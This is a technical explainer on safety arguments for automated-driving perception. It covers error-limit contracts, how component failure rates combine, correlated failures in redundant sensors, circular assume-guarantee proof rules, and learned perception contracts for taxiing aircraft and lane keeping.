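The contracts helped to locate faults. In 45 crashes, the decision part failed to brake although the planner had calculated a dangerously short distance. Examining only the neural network's perception errors would have missed this. In three crashes, the car and its components had met all their contracts. Another car had hit the automated car from behind and dragged it along, which the test framework wrongly counted as a frontal crash.

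The same monitors would have worked poorly as an alarm, because at least 107 of the 169 runs with a perception violation ended without a crash. A car that made an emergency stop at every violation would have stopped in more than half of all runs, usually unnecessarily. The perception contract forbids even a momentary error, whereas a hazardous error pattern accounts for how long errors last, so a monitor based on such a pattern should give fewer false alarms.

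The alarm would also have come late. By the study's calculation, only one of the 62 crashes had a final period in which the car still had enough distance to stop. One likely reason is that InterFuser detects nothing beyond 20 metres. At the assumed braking of 4.6 m/s², a car needs all of that distance to stop from 49 km/h, so at higher speeds it detects a stationary obstacle too late to stop.

Another likely reason is that other cars cut in at close range. Over the whole runs, the other cars violated one of the study's assumptions 146 times. This assumption concerns the step from safety into danger. Goyal and colleagues found no violation of their assumptions about the other cars in the final periods and concluded that the assumptions were correct, but the final period begins only after that step. Some of the crashes that the study attributes to perception or control may therefore have begun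 with a manoeuvre that the contract excluded.

On a real road, the car cannot monitor the perception contract in this way, because it does not know the true positions. The control contract is easier to monitor because it refers to the estimated positions, the car's own speed and the brake command, all of which the car can record. Researchers have also derived weakest assumptions that a car can monitor from its own estimates.

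Engineers can still find many perception errors afterwards in recordings. If a car on a straight road first detects a stopped vehicle at 15 metres, they can count the earlier frames in which the detector should have seen it. Suppose 10,000 cars each drive for an hour a day and approach a stopped car 80 times in that hour. At the limit of 1.25 × 10⁻⁹ per approach, the hazardous pattern would occur about once in 1,000 days across the whole fleet. If the detector is within its limit, there is only about a 3% chance that the pattern would occur in the first month.

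Confirming the limit at 95% confidence would take much longer. The fleet would need more than eight years without a hazardous pattern, and the engineers would have to be sure they had not missed one. If the supplier retrains the detector during that time, ISO/PAS 8800 requires new approval, and the count of failure-free approaches restarts at zero for the new version.

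## When do guarantees about the parts add up to one about the whole?

Even if every component stays within its error limit, the integrator still has to work out how often the whole car may fail. Adding the limits gives a safe upper bound, no matter how the failures depend on each other. Multiplying them gives a far lower figure, but this is valid only if the failures are independent or the engineers have separately limited how often they coincide.

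### Adding limits

Suppose errors in the detector may cause at most 6 × 10⁻⁸ crashes an hour, errors in the speed estimate 3 × 10⁻⁸, and faults in the brakes 1 × 10⁻⁸. If no crash can happen without at least one of these failures, the car crashes at most 10⁻⁷ times an hour. This extends the rule for the planner's two inputs to any number of failures:

P(F₁ or F₂ or … or Fₙ) ≤ P(F₁) + P(F₂) + … + P(Fₙ).

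The sum of the limits is higher than the true failure rate if failures coincide, but not by much. Suppose the three components fail exactly as often as their limits allow, and the two that fail less often do so only when the detector fails. The true rate is then 6 × 10⁻⁸ instead of 10⁻⁷. With n components, the sum is at most n times the largest limit.

Addition still works if one limit holds only while another component does its job. A tracker's developers may have tested it only with detector output that meets the detector's contract. Let F₁ be a violation by the detector and F₂ one by the tracker. Then

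P(F₁ or F₂) = P(F₁) + P(F₂ and not F₁) ≤ ε₁ + ε₂,

where ε₂ limits the tracker's failures on approaches in which the detector meets its contract. Nobody needs to know what the tracker does on the other approaches, because ε₁ already counts all of them as failures.

### Multiplying limits

The probability that two failures occur together is

P(F₁ and F₂) = P(F₁) × P(F₂ given F₁).

The last factor is the rate of the second failure when the first has occurred. Multiplying the two limits uses the overall rate of F₂ instead. Suppose a laser scanner misses the stopped car in one approach in 1,000, but misses it in half of the approaches in which the camera does, because fog affects both. The correct factor is then 0.5, and the product of the two limits is 500 times too low.

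Two kinds of safety argument depend on multiplying error probabilities. One infers the rate of long error sequences from the rate of single errors. The other combines the error rates of redundant sensors.

### A car that the detector never finds

The small-city car approaches a stopped car 80 times per hour. A hypothetical detector for it misses ordinary cars in 2% of frames, at random, but one stopped car in a million looks so unusual that the detector misses it in every frame. The hazardous pattern is again 14 or more misses in at most 55 frames, and every occurrence counts as a crash.

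| | Ordinary cars | Cars never found | All approaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miss rate per frame | 2% | 100% | 2.0001% |
| Share of approaches with the pattern | 3.3 × 10⁻¹² | 1 | 10⁻⁶ |
| Contribution to crashes per hour | 2.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 8 × 10⁻⁵ | 8 × 10⁻⁵ |

The average miss rate is well within the example contract's limit of 3.1% per frame, but the crash rate is 800 times the budget of 10⁻⁷ per hour.

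A test of single frames is very unlikely to reveal the problem. If the supplier takes one frame from each of 1,600 approaches, the chance that any of them shows such a car is 0.16%. For a 95% chance of seeing such a car, the supplier would need three million approaches, or 37,500 hours of driving.

Misses can also persist because the sensor provides no information about an object, which *Vehicular Multi-object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (2019) lists as one of the two causes of false negatives. For example, a parked van may hide the stopped car for most of the approach.

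Without evidence about the dependence between misses, an average miss rate of p guarantees little. By the same calculation as for the KITTI detector, up to 55p/14 of all approaches could contain the hazardous pattern, which is 12% for p = 3.1%. To guarantee the limit of 1.25 × 10⁻⁹ this way, the detector would have to miss at most one frame in three billion.

For the binomial formula, it is enough that the chance of a miss in the next frame never exceeds 3.1%, whatever happened in the earlier frames of the approach, so the frames need not be fully independent. The invented detector fails this condition badly. Suppose it has missed the car in the first four frames. It would miss an ordinary car four times in a row with probability 0.02⁴, or 1.6 × 10⁻⁷, which is less than the one-in-a-million chance that the car is unusual. The car is therefore unusual with a probability of about 86%, and the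 chance of a fifth miss is also about 86%, compared with 2% for an ordinary car.

Salay and colleagues propose using the binomial formula for typical cars and a separate formula for atypical ones, in which a single miss would count as a miss in all later frames. This would correct the arithmetic, but the developers would have to know how many cars on the road are atypical. In the example, their estimate would have to be accurate to within about one car in a billion, and a car may be atypical for a network without looking strange to a person.

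The contract therefore has to limit the pattern itself. Testing that limit directly takes about 2.4 billion approaches without a failure, as calculated above, so car makers look to redundancy for an argument that needs less testing.

### Can redundant sensors multiply their error rates?

*Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?* (Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic, 2021) estimates that developers would need at least 1.5 trillion labelled frames to show by direct testing that a perception system causes fewer deaths than human drivers do in Germany, by a suitable margin. Labelling them would cost at least 1.16 trillion euros, about a third of Germany's gross domestic product in 2019.

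Redundancy would make the test much smaller if failures were independent. Suppose n systems each look for the stopped car, and the car is in danger only if all of them miss it. If the tolerable rate of joint failure is p, each system may fail at a rate of p^(1/n). To show this with an overall confidence of 1 − α, each system needs

N = ln(n/α) / p^(1/n)

trials without a failure. For two systems, a limit of 1.25 × 10⁻⁹ and 95% confidence, this gives about 104,000 approaches for each system. At 80 approaches an hour, each test would take 1,300 hours instead of 30 million.

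The best-known argument of this kind comes from Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, who introduced a set of driving rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). They propose three sensing subsystems that decide by majority. The majority is wrong only if at least two subsystems make the same kind of mistake. If each makes it with probability p, and any two make it together with a probability of at most cp², then

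P(the majority is wrong) ≤ 3cp²,

because there are three pairs. The number c measures dependence and equals 1 if the subsystems are independent. With p = 10⁻⁵ and c = 1, the bound is 3 × 10⁻¹⁰. By their estimate, developers could then validate each subsystem with about 10⁵ examples instead of the 10⁹ needed for the whole.

The majority vote is a compromise between missed obstacles and false alarms. If the car braked whenever any subsystem reported an obstacle, it would miss one only if all three failed, but their false alarms would add up. If it braked only when all three agreed, false alarms would be rarer, but the misses would add up. With a majority vote, either kind of mistake requires at least two subsystems to be wrong together, so their error rates are multiplied in pairs.

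Each subsystem must also work without the others. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach to Safe and Scalable Automated Vehicles* (2020) points out that the usual design merges camera, radar and laser data into one picture of the surroundings. The sensors' fields of view overlap, but the car probably cannot drive safely if one of them fails, because it needs all three for an accurate picture. The paper recommends two separate sensing channels, each able to guide the car alone. If each channel fails with probability p, independently of the other, both fail with probability p².

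Separate channels do not depend on each other's data, but they can still fail for the same reason. The case for multiplying their failure probabilities is therefore only as strong as the evidence that such common causes are rare.

### Evidence on common failures

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Programmers at two universities wrote 27 versions, and the researchers ran all of them on one million inputs. More than one version failed on 1,255 of these inputs, and on two inputs eight versions failed together. Independent failures would have coincided far less often, so Knight and Leveson rejected the assumption of independence for these programs. Some inputs were harder than others, and programmers working separately made mistakes on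 the same ones.

Neural networks show the same effect. Gottschalk and colleagues trained image classifiers on small public datasets and gave them different training data, architectures and starting values. Even the most diverse networks made errors with a correlation of nearly 0.60, where 0 means no correlation and 1 means that the networks always fail together. If two systems each fail with probability p and their failures have correlation ρ, the probability of a joint failure is

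p² + ρp(1 − p).

If two systems each fail with probability p = 10⁻⁵ and their failures are independent, both fail with probability 10⁻¹⁰. If their failures have a correlation of 0.6, that probability rises to about 6 × 10⁻⁶, so the second system would prevent only 40% of the first one's failures. In the earlier bound, c would be about 60,000.

Gottschalk and colleagues also tried to train groups of up to five networks to be independent. They could reduce the average correlation to zero, but the individual networks then performed worse. Using different sensors, which they simulated with images of three-dimensional digits seen from up to five directions, helped more. The correlation fell, but not enough to reduce the amount of test data needed as much as they had hoped.

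These were toy images, and the five "sensors" were views of the same object. A radar and a camera differ much more than those views did. Shalev-Shwartz and his co-authors argue that bad weather affects cameras but hardly affects radar, and that irrelevant metal objects can mislead radar but not cameras. Fog and rain affect both cameras and laser scanners, but in their view the camera would tend to miss real objects and the scanner would tend to report false ones, so the two would rarely make the same mistake.

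According to *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the assumption that sensors fail independently holds reasonably well for isolated environmental conditions, such as low sun that blinds a camera while the radar still measures distances. The assumption can fail when software freezes or delays the data before the system combines them, or when the calibration is wrong, so that the system has a false record of where its sensors are mounted. With wrong calibration, objects appear in the wrong place although every sensor seems healthy, and giving more weight to the better sensor does not help.

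Small tests of each subsystem cannot show that the whole system meets a limit of 10⁻⁹ failures per approach. Suppose a common cause makes all subsystems miss the stopped car in one approach in a million. That rate is 1,000 times the limit, but a test of 100,000 approaches has only a 10% chance of including even one such case. To rule out such a cause by testing, developers would have to run the subsystems together for about three billion approaches, and redundancy was meant to make that test unnecessary.

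Engineers can still use redundancy without assuming independence. Two systems never fail together more often than the more reliable one fails, so the smaller of their two failure limits is a safe bound on joint failure. To claim a lower bound, engineers need a separate limit on common causes. If common causes produce joint failures at a rate of at most b, and each system's remaining failures are independent with probability p, the total is at most b + p². If the total limit is 1.25 × 10⁻⁹ and p = 3 × 10⁻⁵, then p² is 9 × 10⁻¹⁰, which leaves only 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ for b. Evidence for such a small number has to come mainly from the design, such as separate power supplies, clocks, software and training data.

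### Manoeuvres that tolerate misperception

A planner can also reduce the effect of errors by the way it combines many small observations. In *Safer Than Perception*, Fränzle and Hein start from the condition that a car checks before a risky manoeuvre, such as driving into the oncoming lane to avoid an obstacle. A classifier labels each cell in a grid of the car's surroundings, and the condition combines dozens or hundreds of these labels with "and", "or" and "not".

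In their example, flat objects on the road matter only if they cover at least six cells, since the car can pass over smaller ones or steer around them within its lane. The obvious condition for avoiding an obstacle is that at least one of the 15 cells ahead contains one. But because a real obstacle always covers six cells or more, the car could equally require two, three or up to six occupied cells. With perfect perception, all these conditions give the same result. With a classifier that detects an occupied cell 85% of the time and wrongly reports an empty one as occupied 20% of the time, they differ greatly:

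| Occupied cells required | False alarm on an empty road | Detection of one six-cell obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96.5% | 99.9998% |
| 3 | 60.2% | 99.9% |
| 5 | 16.4% | 95.4% |
| 6 | 6.1% | 83.4% |

The manoeuvre determines which column matters more. If a detected obstacle makes the car swerve into the oncoming lane, false alarms are dangerous, and requiring six cells makes them 16 times rarer. If the car uses the same kind of condition to check that the oncoming lane is free, a missed obstacle is dangerous, and requiring a single cell is safest.

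Fränzle and Hein treat the choice of condition as an optimisation problem. A program considers only conditions that agree with the original in every physically possible situation. It looks for the one that most often permits the manoeuvre when it is justified, while keeping false permissions below a set limit. Listing every combination of reports becomes impractical with more than about 20 reports, so they group combinations that are equally likely. They had not yet reported any experiments.

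The figures in the table assume that errors in different cells are independent. Fränzle and Hein expect errors in neighbouring cells to be dependent and leave this to future work, although they believe the effect will be similar in kind. Its size could be very different. If the classifier misses all six cells of an obstacle together in 15% of cases, the condition that requires one cell misses the obstacle in about 2% of cases instead of 0.00015%. The rate would be higher still if false alarms in the empty cells did not sometimes trigger the condition. The method can make a planner more robust, but relying on its figures requires the same evidence about dependence as relying on a count of missed frames.

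### When two guarantees rest on each other

So far, we have assumed that the components' contracts together rule out a crash. We can prove this with the non-circular rule by showing that one component meets the other's assumption without relying on the other component. But in a car, components often rely on each other.

Suppose hard braking tips the camera towards the road, so the detector finds the stopped car reliably only while the approaching car brakes gently. The planner brakes gently only if the detector has found the stopped car early enough. Let D mean that the detector finds the stopped car throughout the approach, and B that the approaching car brakes gently throughout. The detector's contract assumes B and guarantees D, while the planner's assumes D and guarantees B.

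The two contracts do not guarantee that both D and B hold. If the detector misses the car and the planner then brakes hard, both assumptions are false, so neither component has violated its contract.

The standard definition of contract composition shows exactly what follows. *Contract-Based Decomposition of Temporal Logic Specifications for Networked Systems under Arbitrary Partitions* (2026) first rewrites each guarantee so that it also admits every behaviour outside the assumption. The detector's guarantee becomes "D or not B", and the planner's becomes "B or not D". The combined guarantee is what both allow:

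(D and B) or (neither D nor B).

The combined assumption consists of the behaviours that satisfy both original assumptions, together with those that violate the combined guarantee. Here, that means at least one of D and B holds. The composition therefore says that if either component does its job, both do. It is the strongest contract that follows from the two.

Stating guarantees about the components as probabilities does not by itself make them add up to a guarantee about the whole. If two components share a power supply that fails on half of all approaches, both components fail half the time. Yet each works perfectly whenever the other works, so a contract that assumes the other works could correctly limit each component's probability of failure to zero.

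### When induction over time breaks the circle

The circle disappears if each guarantee depends only on what has already happened. The contracts can be rewritten as follows:

- The detector finds the stopped car in each frame if the car has braked gently up to that frame.
- The planner brakes gently until the next frame if the detector has found the stopped car in every frame so far.

At the first frame, the car is not yet braking hard, so the detector finds the obstacle. The planner then brakes gently until the second frame, so the detector finds the obstacle again, and so on to the end of the approach. For this to fail, one component would have to be the first to break its guarantee, and it would be violating its contract because its assumption would still hold at that moment.

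*Compositional Inductive Invariant Inference via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (2025) uses contracts in which a component may assume A at all time steps and must then guarantee G at all time steps. This form works well for a chain of components, but it is too weak for a circle without a further argument, because it does not specify how long G must hold once A has failed.

The induction works only if the system starts in a safe state. If the car is already braking hard when the stopped car comes into view, neither component has any obligation, so the induction cannot begin. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety faces the same problem between vehicles. Each car may assume that others will not brake harder than a set maximum, and must not exceed that maximum itself. But *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* notes that a building or a parked bus can hide another car until the distance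 is already unsafe. The rules therefore add an assumption about how fast a hidden car may be travelling, so that a careful driver can approach slowly enough to be at a safe distance when it appears.

The circle must also contain a delay. If the detector's result in a frame depends on the braking in that same frame, and the braking depends on the result, both can fail at once, with neither failing first. In a real car, computing time usually provides the delay, but a simplified model without reaction times may omit it.

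Finally, induction over time does not work for guarantees that something will eventually happen. Suppose the planner's contract guarantees that the car will eventually slow down if the detector eventually finds the obstacle, and the detector's contract guarantees that it will eventually find the obstacle if the car eventually slows down. If the car drove on forever at full speed and the detector never found the obstacle, both contracts would still hold. Induction has no first failure to rule out, because at every moment either event could still happen later. Giving each component a deadline removes this difficulty.

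The same argument works for error limits. Let ε₁ and ε₂ be the highest probabilities that the detector and the planner fail in a given frame if neither has failed before, with the delay just described. The probability of any failure in 55 frames is then at most 55(ε₁ + ε₂), which is 1.1 × 10⁻⁹ when both limits are 10⁻¹¹. This bound now covers the shared power supply, because its first failure counts toward both components' limits.

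The example contract for the small-city detector is also circular. It requires that the tracker has already picked up the stopped car when the approach begins, which can only happen if the detector found the car earlier. If the detector never finds a certain car, this condition is not met, so the detector technically does not violate the contract even though a crash follows. To close this gap, the contract must also limit how often the detector fails to find a stopped car before the approach begins, and the integrator must add that rate to the budget.

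### What circular rules cannot do

A proof rule is sound if its conclusion is true whenever its premises are. It is complete if, for every system that has the required property, some choice of assumptions makes the premises true. Giannakopoulou and Păsăreanu show that the non-circular rule is both sound and complete. Completeness is easy to prove because the second component itself can serve as the assumption, although this choice saves no work.

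Patrick Maier's 2003 paper *Compositional Circular Assume-Guarantee Rules Cannot Be Sound and Complete* proves the claim in its title for rules that are circular and compositional in Maier's sense. Engineers can apply a compositional rule by examining the components separately, without checking the assembled system. A safety argument needs a sound rule, so it must give up completeness, and some safe systems will have no proof under the rule. An engineer who fails to find a circular proof therefore cannot conclude that the car is unsafe.

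The theorem applies to rules of the form Maier defined, not to every circular argument. *Automated Circular Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (Elkader, Grumberg, Păsăreanu and Shoham, 2018) uses a circular rule that is both sound and complete. The rule's premises include the induction over time, as do the rewritten contracts for the detector and the planner. The paper's algorithm searches for suitable assumptions automatically and uses failed attempts to narrow the search.

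### Rules for systems with probabilities

The rules above prove that an event never happens, whereas a detector's contract limits how often one happens. Kwiatkowska, Norman, Parker and Qu adapted the non-circular rule to such limits in *Assume-Guarantee Verification for Probabilistic Systems* (2010). They model each component as a probabilistic automaton, a machine that moves between states. Some steps are random with known probabilities, and others are open choices, which represent anything the model does not fix, such as the order in which two components act. A guarantee must hold however these choices turn out.

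The rule has the same shape as before, with a probability attached to each property:

1. ⟨A⟩≥a M1 ⟨P⟩≥p
2. ⟨true⟩ M2 ⟨A⟩≥a

Therefore ⟨true⟩ M1 ∥ M2 ⟨P⟩≥p.

The first premise is that P holds with probability at least p under every set of choices for which A holds with probability at least a. In the braking example, M2 is the detector with its sensor, and A means the detector misses the stopped car in fewer than 14 frames of an approach. M1 is the rest of the car, and P means no crash occurs. If a = 1 − 1.25 × 10⁻⁹ and the car can crash only when A fails, then p has the same value as a.

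Suppose the rest of the car can also cause a crash, with a probability of 10⁻⁹, when the detector works. In the worst case, the two kinds of failure never coincide, and p falls to 1 − 2.25 × 10⁻⁹, which is 1 minus the sum of the two limits. The rule does not assume that the failures are independent, because the first premise already covers the worst way they could be related.

This protection makes the first premise harder to check. An ordinary check searches for the choices that make a crash most likely. This one must search only among choices that also keep A sufficiently probable, so it has to track two probabilities at once. Kwiatkowska and her co-authors do this with linear programming, a standard method for finding the best value under linear constraints.

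The effort grows with the number of combined states of the component and the assumption. As a rough example, the assumption needs 15 states to count up to 14 misses, and the tracker needs 10 to count consecutive ones. If the model divides speed and distance into 100 steps each, these multiply to 1.5 million combined states. A second assumption with a counter of the same size would raise this to 22.5 million.

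Someone also has to find the assumption. Giannakopoulou and Păsăreanu describe how the L* algorithm can learn one for non-probabilistic components. It tests whether particular sequences of events are harmless, constructs an assumption, and corrects it whenever a check produces a counterexample. Later work applied this kind of learning to the probabilistic rule. But that rule is not complete, so for some safe systems no assumption of the required form exists.

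For a neural network, the second premise still has to be established by testing, and tests do not produce an exact probability. Recent theory has begun to address this. *Compositional Reasoning for Parametric Probabilistic Automata* (2025) covers models in which probabilities can be unknown parameters instead of fixed numbers. In the braking example, the integrator could leave the detector's rate as x and derive a bound of x + 10⁻⁹ once. After each retraining, only x would change. *Compositional Reasoning for Probabilistic Automata with Uncertainty* (2026) covers models whose probabilities are uncertain, as they normally are when the only evidence is a confidence interval.

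An upper limit on each error rate is not always enough in such a model, because more errors of one kind can reduce the risk from another. If retraining removes false alarms that kept the car slow, crashes from missed detections could become more frequent even though no error rate has risen. The integrator then needs to know the lowest possible rate of false alarms as well as the highest.

Other work combines evidence about a single component. *ScenicProver* (2025), a framework for checking systems with learned components, distinguishes two ways to do this. Suppose one contract limits a detector's misses in daylight, and another limits its distance errors on dry roads. Their conjunction applies each limit wherever that limit's own condition holds, so it still covers misses on a wet road in daylight and distance errors on a dry road at night. Strong merge gives both guarantees, but only in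 daylight on a dry road. The result is simpler to use in a larger proof but leaves out conditions in which one of the guarantees still holds.

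## What other forms can the contract take?

Besides error limits, researchers have written contracts for neural networks as automata that accept only safe outputs, as bounds on each output, as minimum detection rates, and as formulas in temporal logic. These forms differ in how they treat timing and in what engineers still have to show about the network.

### An automaton that accepts the safe outputs

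Păsăreanu and colleagues developed their method on the taxiing aircraft mentioned earlier. A camera photographs the taxiway, and a network called TaxiNet estimates the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its angle to it. A controller then steers left, right or straight ahead. The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the line and turn no more than 35 degrees away from it.

The researchers divided the distance into three bands (left, centre and right) and the angle into three (left, straight and right). The centre band extends 2.7 metres to either side, and "straight" covers about 12 degrees to either side. This gives the network nine possible outputs, such as "centre, heading left".

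The contract can also be an automaton, a machine with a finite number of states that changes state with each action it observes. It can refer only to certain actions, such as estimates and true positions. The weakest assumption is the most permissive contract over these actions that keeps the aircraft safe with the given controller.

An algorithm constructs the weakest assumption as follows:

1. Compose M with an automaton for the violated property. The result has an error state, and every path to it is a way for the aircraft to leave the taxiway or turn too far.
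2. Hide the actions outside Σ, such as steering commands, by replacing them with a silent action.
3. Trace the error backwards. If M can reach the error state through silent steps or changes in the true position alone, no estimate can prevent the accident, so the state before these steps also counts as an error.
4. Make the automaton deterministic. After the hiding, one observed sequence can lead to several states. The algorithm merges them, and if any of them is an error, the merged state is an error too.
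5. Complete the automaton. Sequences that M never produces lead to an extra state that permits everything.
6. Remove the error state and all transitions into it.

Because of the merging, the contract permits a sequence only if no system behavior consistent with it ends in an error. The backward tracing makes no difference in the taxiing model, and Păsăreanu and colleagues leave it out of another version of their paper.

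When the aircraft is in the right band and heading right, only steering left is safe, because steering right turns the aircraft too far and steering straight ahead takes it off the taxiway. The controller steers left for three of the nine estimates: "right, heading right", "right, straight" and "centre, heading right". The contract permits these three and forbids the other six. When the aircraft is in the centre and heading straight, the contract permits all nine, because no single command can cause an accident from there.

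A second algorithm extracts such a rule for each true position where some estimates are dangerous. A network whose estimates satisfy all the rules also satisfies the contract, and developers can test the rules on single labelled images instead of sequences. The study's industrial partner uses the rules to help write the network's requirements.

The rules allow some errors that an accuracy score would count. When the aircraft was in the left band, TaxiNet placed it in the centre 68% of the time. But if the aircraft is also heading left, the controller steers right whether TaxiNet places it in the left band or the centre. If errors in distance and angle are independent, the published error rates imply that only about 3% of estimates in this situation break the rule.

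The automata also stay small. With nine possible outputs, M has 99 states and the contract for the estimates has seven. With 303 outputs, M has 92,709 states and the contract has 301. A laptop computed this larger contract in 82 seconds.

### What a monitor loses by seeing only estimates

An onboard monitor needs a contract that refers only to the estimates, and such a contract is never more permissive than one that also refers to the true state.

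In the taxiing model, the contract loses nothing, because the monitor can work out the aircraft's true position from the estimates the controller has acted on. It can do this because the aircraft always starts in the centre, heading straight, and each command has one fixed result. The contract's seven states correspond to the seven positions the aircraft can safely reach.

This changes if the starting position is uncertain, for example if the aircraft may start in either the left or the right band, heading straight. Steering left is dangerous in the left band, and steering right is dangerous in the right band. A contract that refers only to estimates must therefore require outputs that make the controller steer straight ahead, such as "centre, straight". Even a perfect network would break this contract, because in the left band it would correctly report "left, straight" and the controller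 would steer right.

If the aircraft may be either in the left band heading left or in the right band heading right, no command is safe in both cases, so no network can satisfy the contract.

### How often does a real network break the contract?

Păsăreanu and colleagues used PRISM, a program that analyses probabilistic models, to confirm that the modelled aircraft always stays safe with the monitor, which aborts the run as soon as an estimate breaks the contract. This guarantee assumes that the model of the controller and the aircraft is correct and that aborting is itself safe.

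To find out how often the monitor would intervene, they measured TaxiNet's error rates on 11,108 images and added them to the model. For both versions of the network they compared, the probability of a violation approaches 1 as the aircraft keeps taxiing, but it grows much more slowly for the more accurate version.

The paper gives the error rates used in the model, so the risk can be calculated step by step. The probability of a violation within the first ten estimates is about 49%, and about 7% of the remaining runs end at each later estimate. The model is too coarse to predict how a real aircraft would behave, because a single step can move the aircraft from one band to the next. But the figures show that a monitor can guarantee safety and still be impractical because it interrupts the aircraft too often.

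### Bounds on each single output

Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues (2023), in *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems*, compare each estimate with the true state at that moment. They start from an invariant, a condition that holds at the start, that every step preserves, and that guarantees safety. Engineers first prove the invariant for a controller with perfect perception. A perception contract is then a condition PC(p, e) on the true value p and the estimate e such that

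if Inv and PC(p, e) hold, Inv still holds after the controller has acted on e.

This must be true in every state that satisfies the invariant and has the true value p, whatever the speed or road surface. The vehicle stays safe if the network always meets the contract and the model covers everything that can happen in the real surroundings.

The main experiment simulated a small electric vehicle in a lane 4 metres wide. A network called LaneNet detects the lane, which gives the vehicle's distance d from the centre line in metres and its angle ψ to the line in radians. With V = √(d² + ψ²), the invariant is

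V after the step ≤ max(V before the step, ρ).

If ρ is 0, V may never increase. This is too strict near the centre line, where a tiny error can put the vehicle's estimated position on the wrong side and make it steer away from the line. The researchers therefore also used ρ = 1. The vehicle starts at most 1.2 metres from the line and at most 15 degrees off its direction, so V is at most 1.23 at the start. The invariant keeps V at or below 1.23, so the vehicle stays within 1.23 metres of the centre line, and the edge of the lane is 2 metres from that line.

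### Learning the bound

Astorga and colleagues doubt that people could write such contracts by hand, so they use a program that learns them from examples. They generated 24,144 simulated camera images with known true positions and divided them into 40 regions by distance and angle. For each region, a learner proposes a decision tree that accepts all the safe outputs in the training data. A solver then searches for a pair, consisting of a true value and an estimate, that the tree accepts but that breaks the invariant. If it finds one, the learner adds the pair as a counterexample and proposes a new tree.

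One learned contract applies when the vehicle is 0.6 to 1.2 metres to the left of the line and heading towards it. If the errors in distance and angle add up to less than 0.163, the network may overstate the angle towards the line by up to 0.132 radians (7.6 degrees). This branch of the contract doesn't limit how much the network may understate the angle, because understating it only makes the vehicle steer harder towards the line.

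For speeds between 2.5 and 3 metres per second and ρ = 1, the program found a contract for each of the 40 regions. In 30 of them, all of the network's outputs on the training images preserved the invariant, and learning took about five minutes per region. The other ten also contained unsafe outputs and took about 15 minutes each.

The researchers then tested contracts for ρ = 1 on 800 simulated drives of 20 seconds each. The contracts correctly classified outputs as safe or unsafe in 99.9% of cases in the safe regions and 88.6% in the other regions. For a farm robot that drives between rows of crops, the figures were 100% and 99.5%. These percentages measure how accurately the contracts classify outputs, not how often the network produces safe ones. If the proofs are correct, the only possible error is rejecting a safe output.

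An earlier method by some of the same researchers used simple shapes, such as spheres, to bound the errors. Here, too, the simpler contract was easier to obtain, taking five seconds per region instead of 98, but it ruled out more of the harmless behaviour. In regions with some unsafe outputs, it covered only about half of the safe outputs on average.

### What remains unproved about the network

As with the detector in the car, nobody can prove that LaneNet satisfies its contract. Astorga and colleagues recommend testing it extensively in places where extra sensors measure the true position.

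Testing outputs against the contract also covers conditions that did not occur in the drive, such as higher speeds. In one image, LaneNet detected two lanes on a three-lane road, so the vehicle did not steer back as it should have. The invariant still held because the speed was low, but it would have failed at a higher speed, and the contract rejects the output in both cases.

In the ten regions with unsafe outputs, the network breaks the contract even on its training images. This happens, for example, when the vehicle is near the edge of the lane and facing away from the centre. A contract for such a region defines which outputs would be safe, but the developers still need a better network.

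Some of the contracts also lack a complete proof. The researchers accepted a contract when the solver returned only false counterexamples, caused by rounding and approximated trigonometric functions. They leave contracts for sequences of images to future work.

### Dividing one contract by another

The Pacti tool of Incer and colleagues calculates the contract for a missing component from the contracts for the whole system and for the components that already exist. If the system's contract is C = (A, G) and the existing part's contract is C′ = (A′, G′), the quotient is

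C / C′ = (A ∩ (G′ ∪ not A′), (A′ ∩ G) ∪ not A ∪ (A′ ∩ not G′)).

The missing component may assume that the system's assumption holds and that the existing part meets its guarantee whenever that part's assumption holds. The missing component must then ensure the system's guarantee and satisfy the existing part's assumption. These requirements do not apply if the system's assumption fails or the existing part violates its contract.

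Suppose a system may output at most 2i + 1 for an input i, and its first component outputs at most 2i. Dividing the system's contract by the first component's contract shows that the second component may add at most 1 to its input. The exact quotient is the most permissive contract for the second component that still keeps the system within its limit. Pacti may return a stricter contract because it simplifies the quotient to include only the second component's inputs and outputs.

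In the main driving example, a car must stop at a crosswalk if a pedestrian is there, but not for another object or an empty crosswalk. Let t be the rate at which the detector correctly recognises each class, and d the distance to the crosswalk, between 1 and 10 units. The system's contract sets a minimum probability of correct behaviour. The controller's contract states the probability it can achieve for a given t:

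| Class | System requires at least | Controller achieves at least | Detector must therefore achieve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 0.99(1 − 0.1d) | 1.58t − 0.622, if t ≥ 0.6 | t ≥ 1.02 − 0.063d and t ≥ 0.6 |
| Other object | 0.8(1 − 0.1d) | 0.068t + 0.93, if t ≥ 0.3 | t ≥ 0.3 |
| Empty | 0.95(1 − 0.1d) | 0.2t + 0.799, if t ≥ 0.6 | t ≥ 0.75 − 0.474d and t ≥ 0.6 |

At a distance of 1, the detector must recognise 95.7% of pedestrians. From a distance of about 6.7 onward, only the controller's minimum of 60% matters. For the other two classes, the controller's minimum is the stricter condition at every distance.

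These numbers illustrate the calculation, but meeting them would not make a car safe. The system's contract requires only an 89% probability of correct behaviour towards pedestrians at a distance of 1, and 0% at a distance of 10. Even with a perfect detector, the controller's contract guarantees only 95.8%. The controller's figures are straight-line lower bounds on calculated probabilities, so this simplification may account for part of the shortfall.

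### From a confusion matrix to a probability of failure

To calculate what the controller achieves, Incer and colleagues use a method described in *Evaluating Perception for System-Level Task Requirements*, a thesis chapter based on papers by Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray. The method starts from the detector's confusion matrix, a table of how often the detector reports each class for each true class. Developers usually have this table already.

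The method turns the table into a Markov chain, a model that moves between states with fixed probabilities. Let x be the true class of whatever is at the crosswalk, and CM(y, x) the probability that the detector reports y. The probability that the car moves from state s to state s′ is

P(s → s′) = the sum of CM(y, x) over all reports y that make the controller move the car from s to s′.

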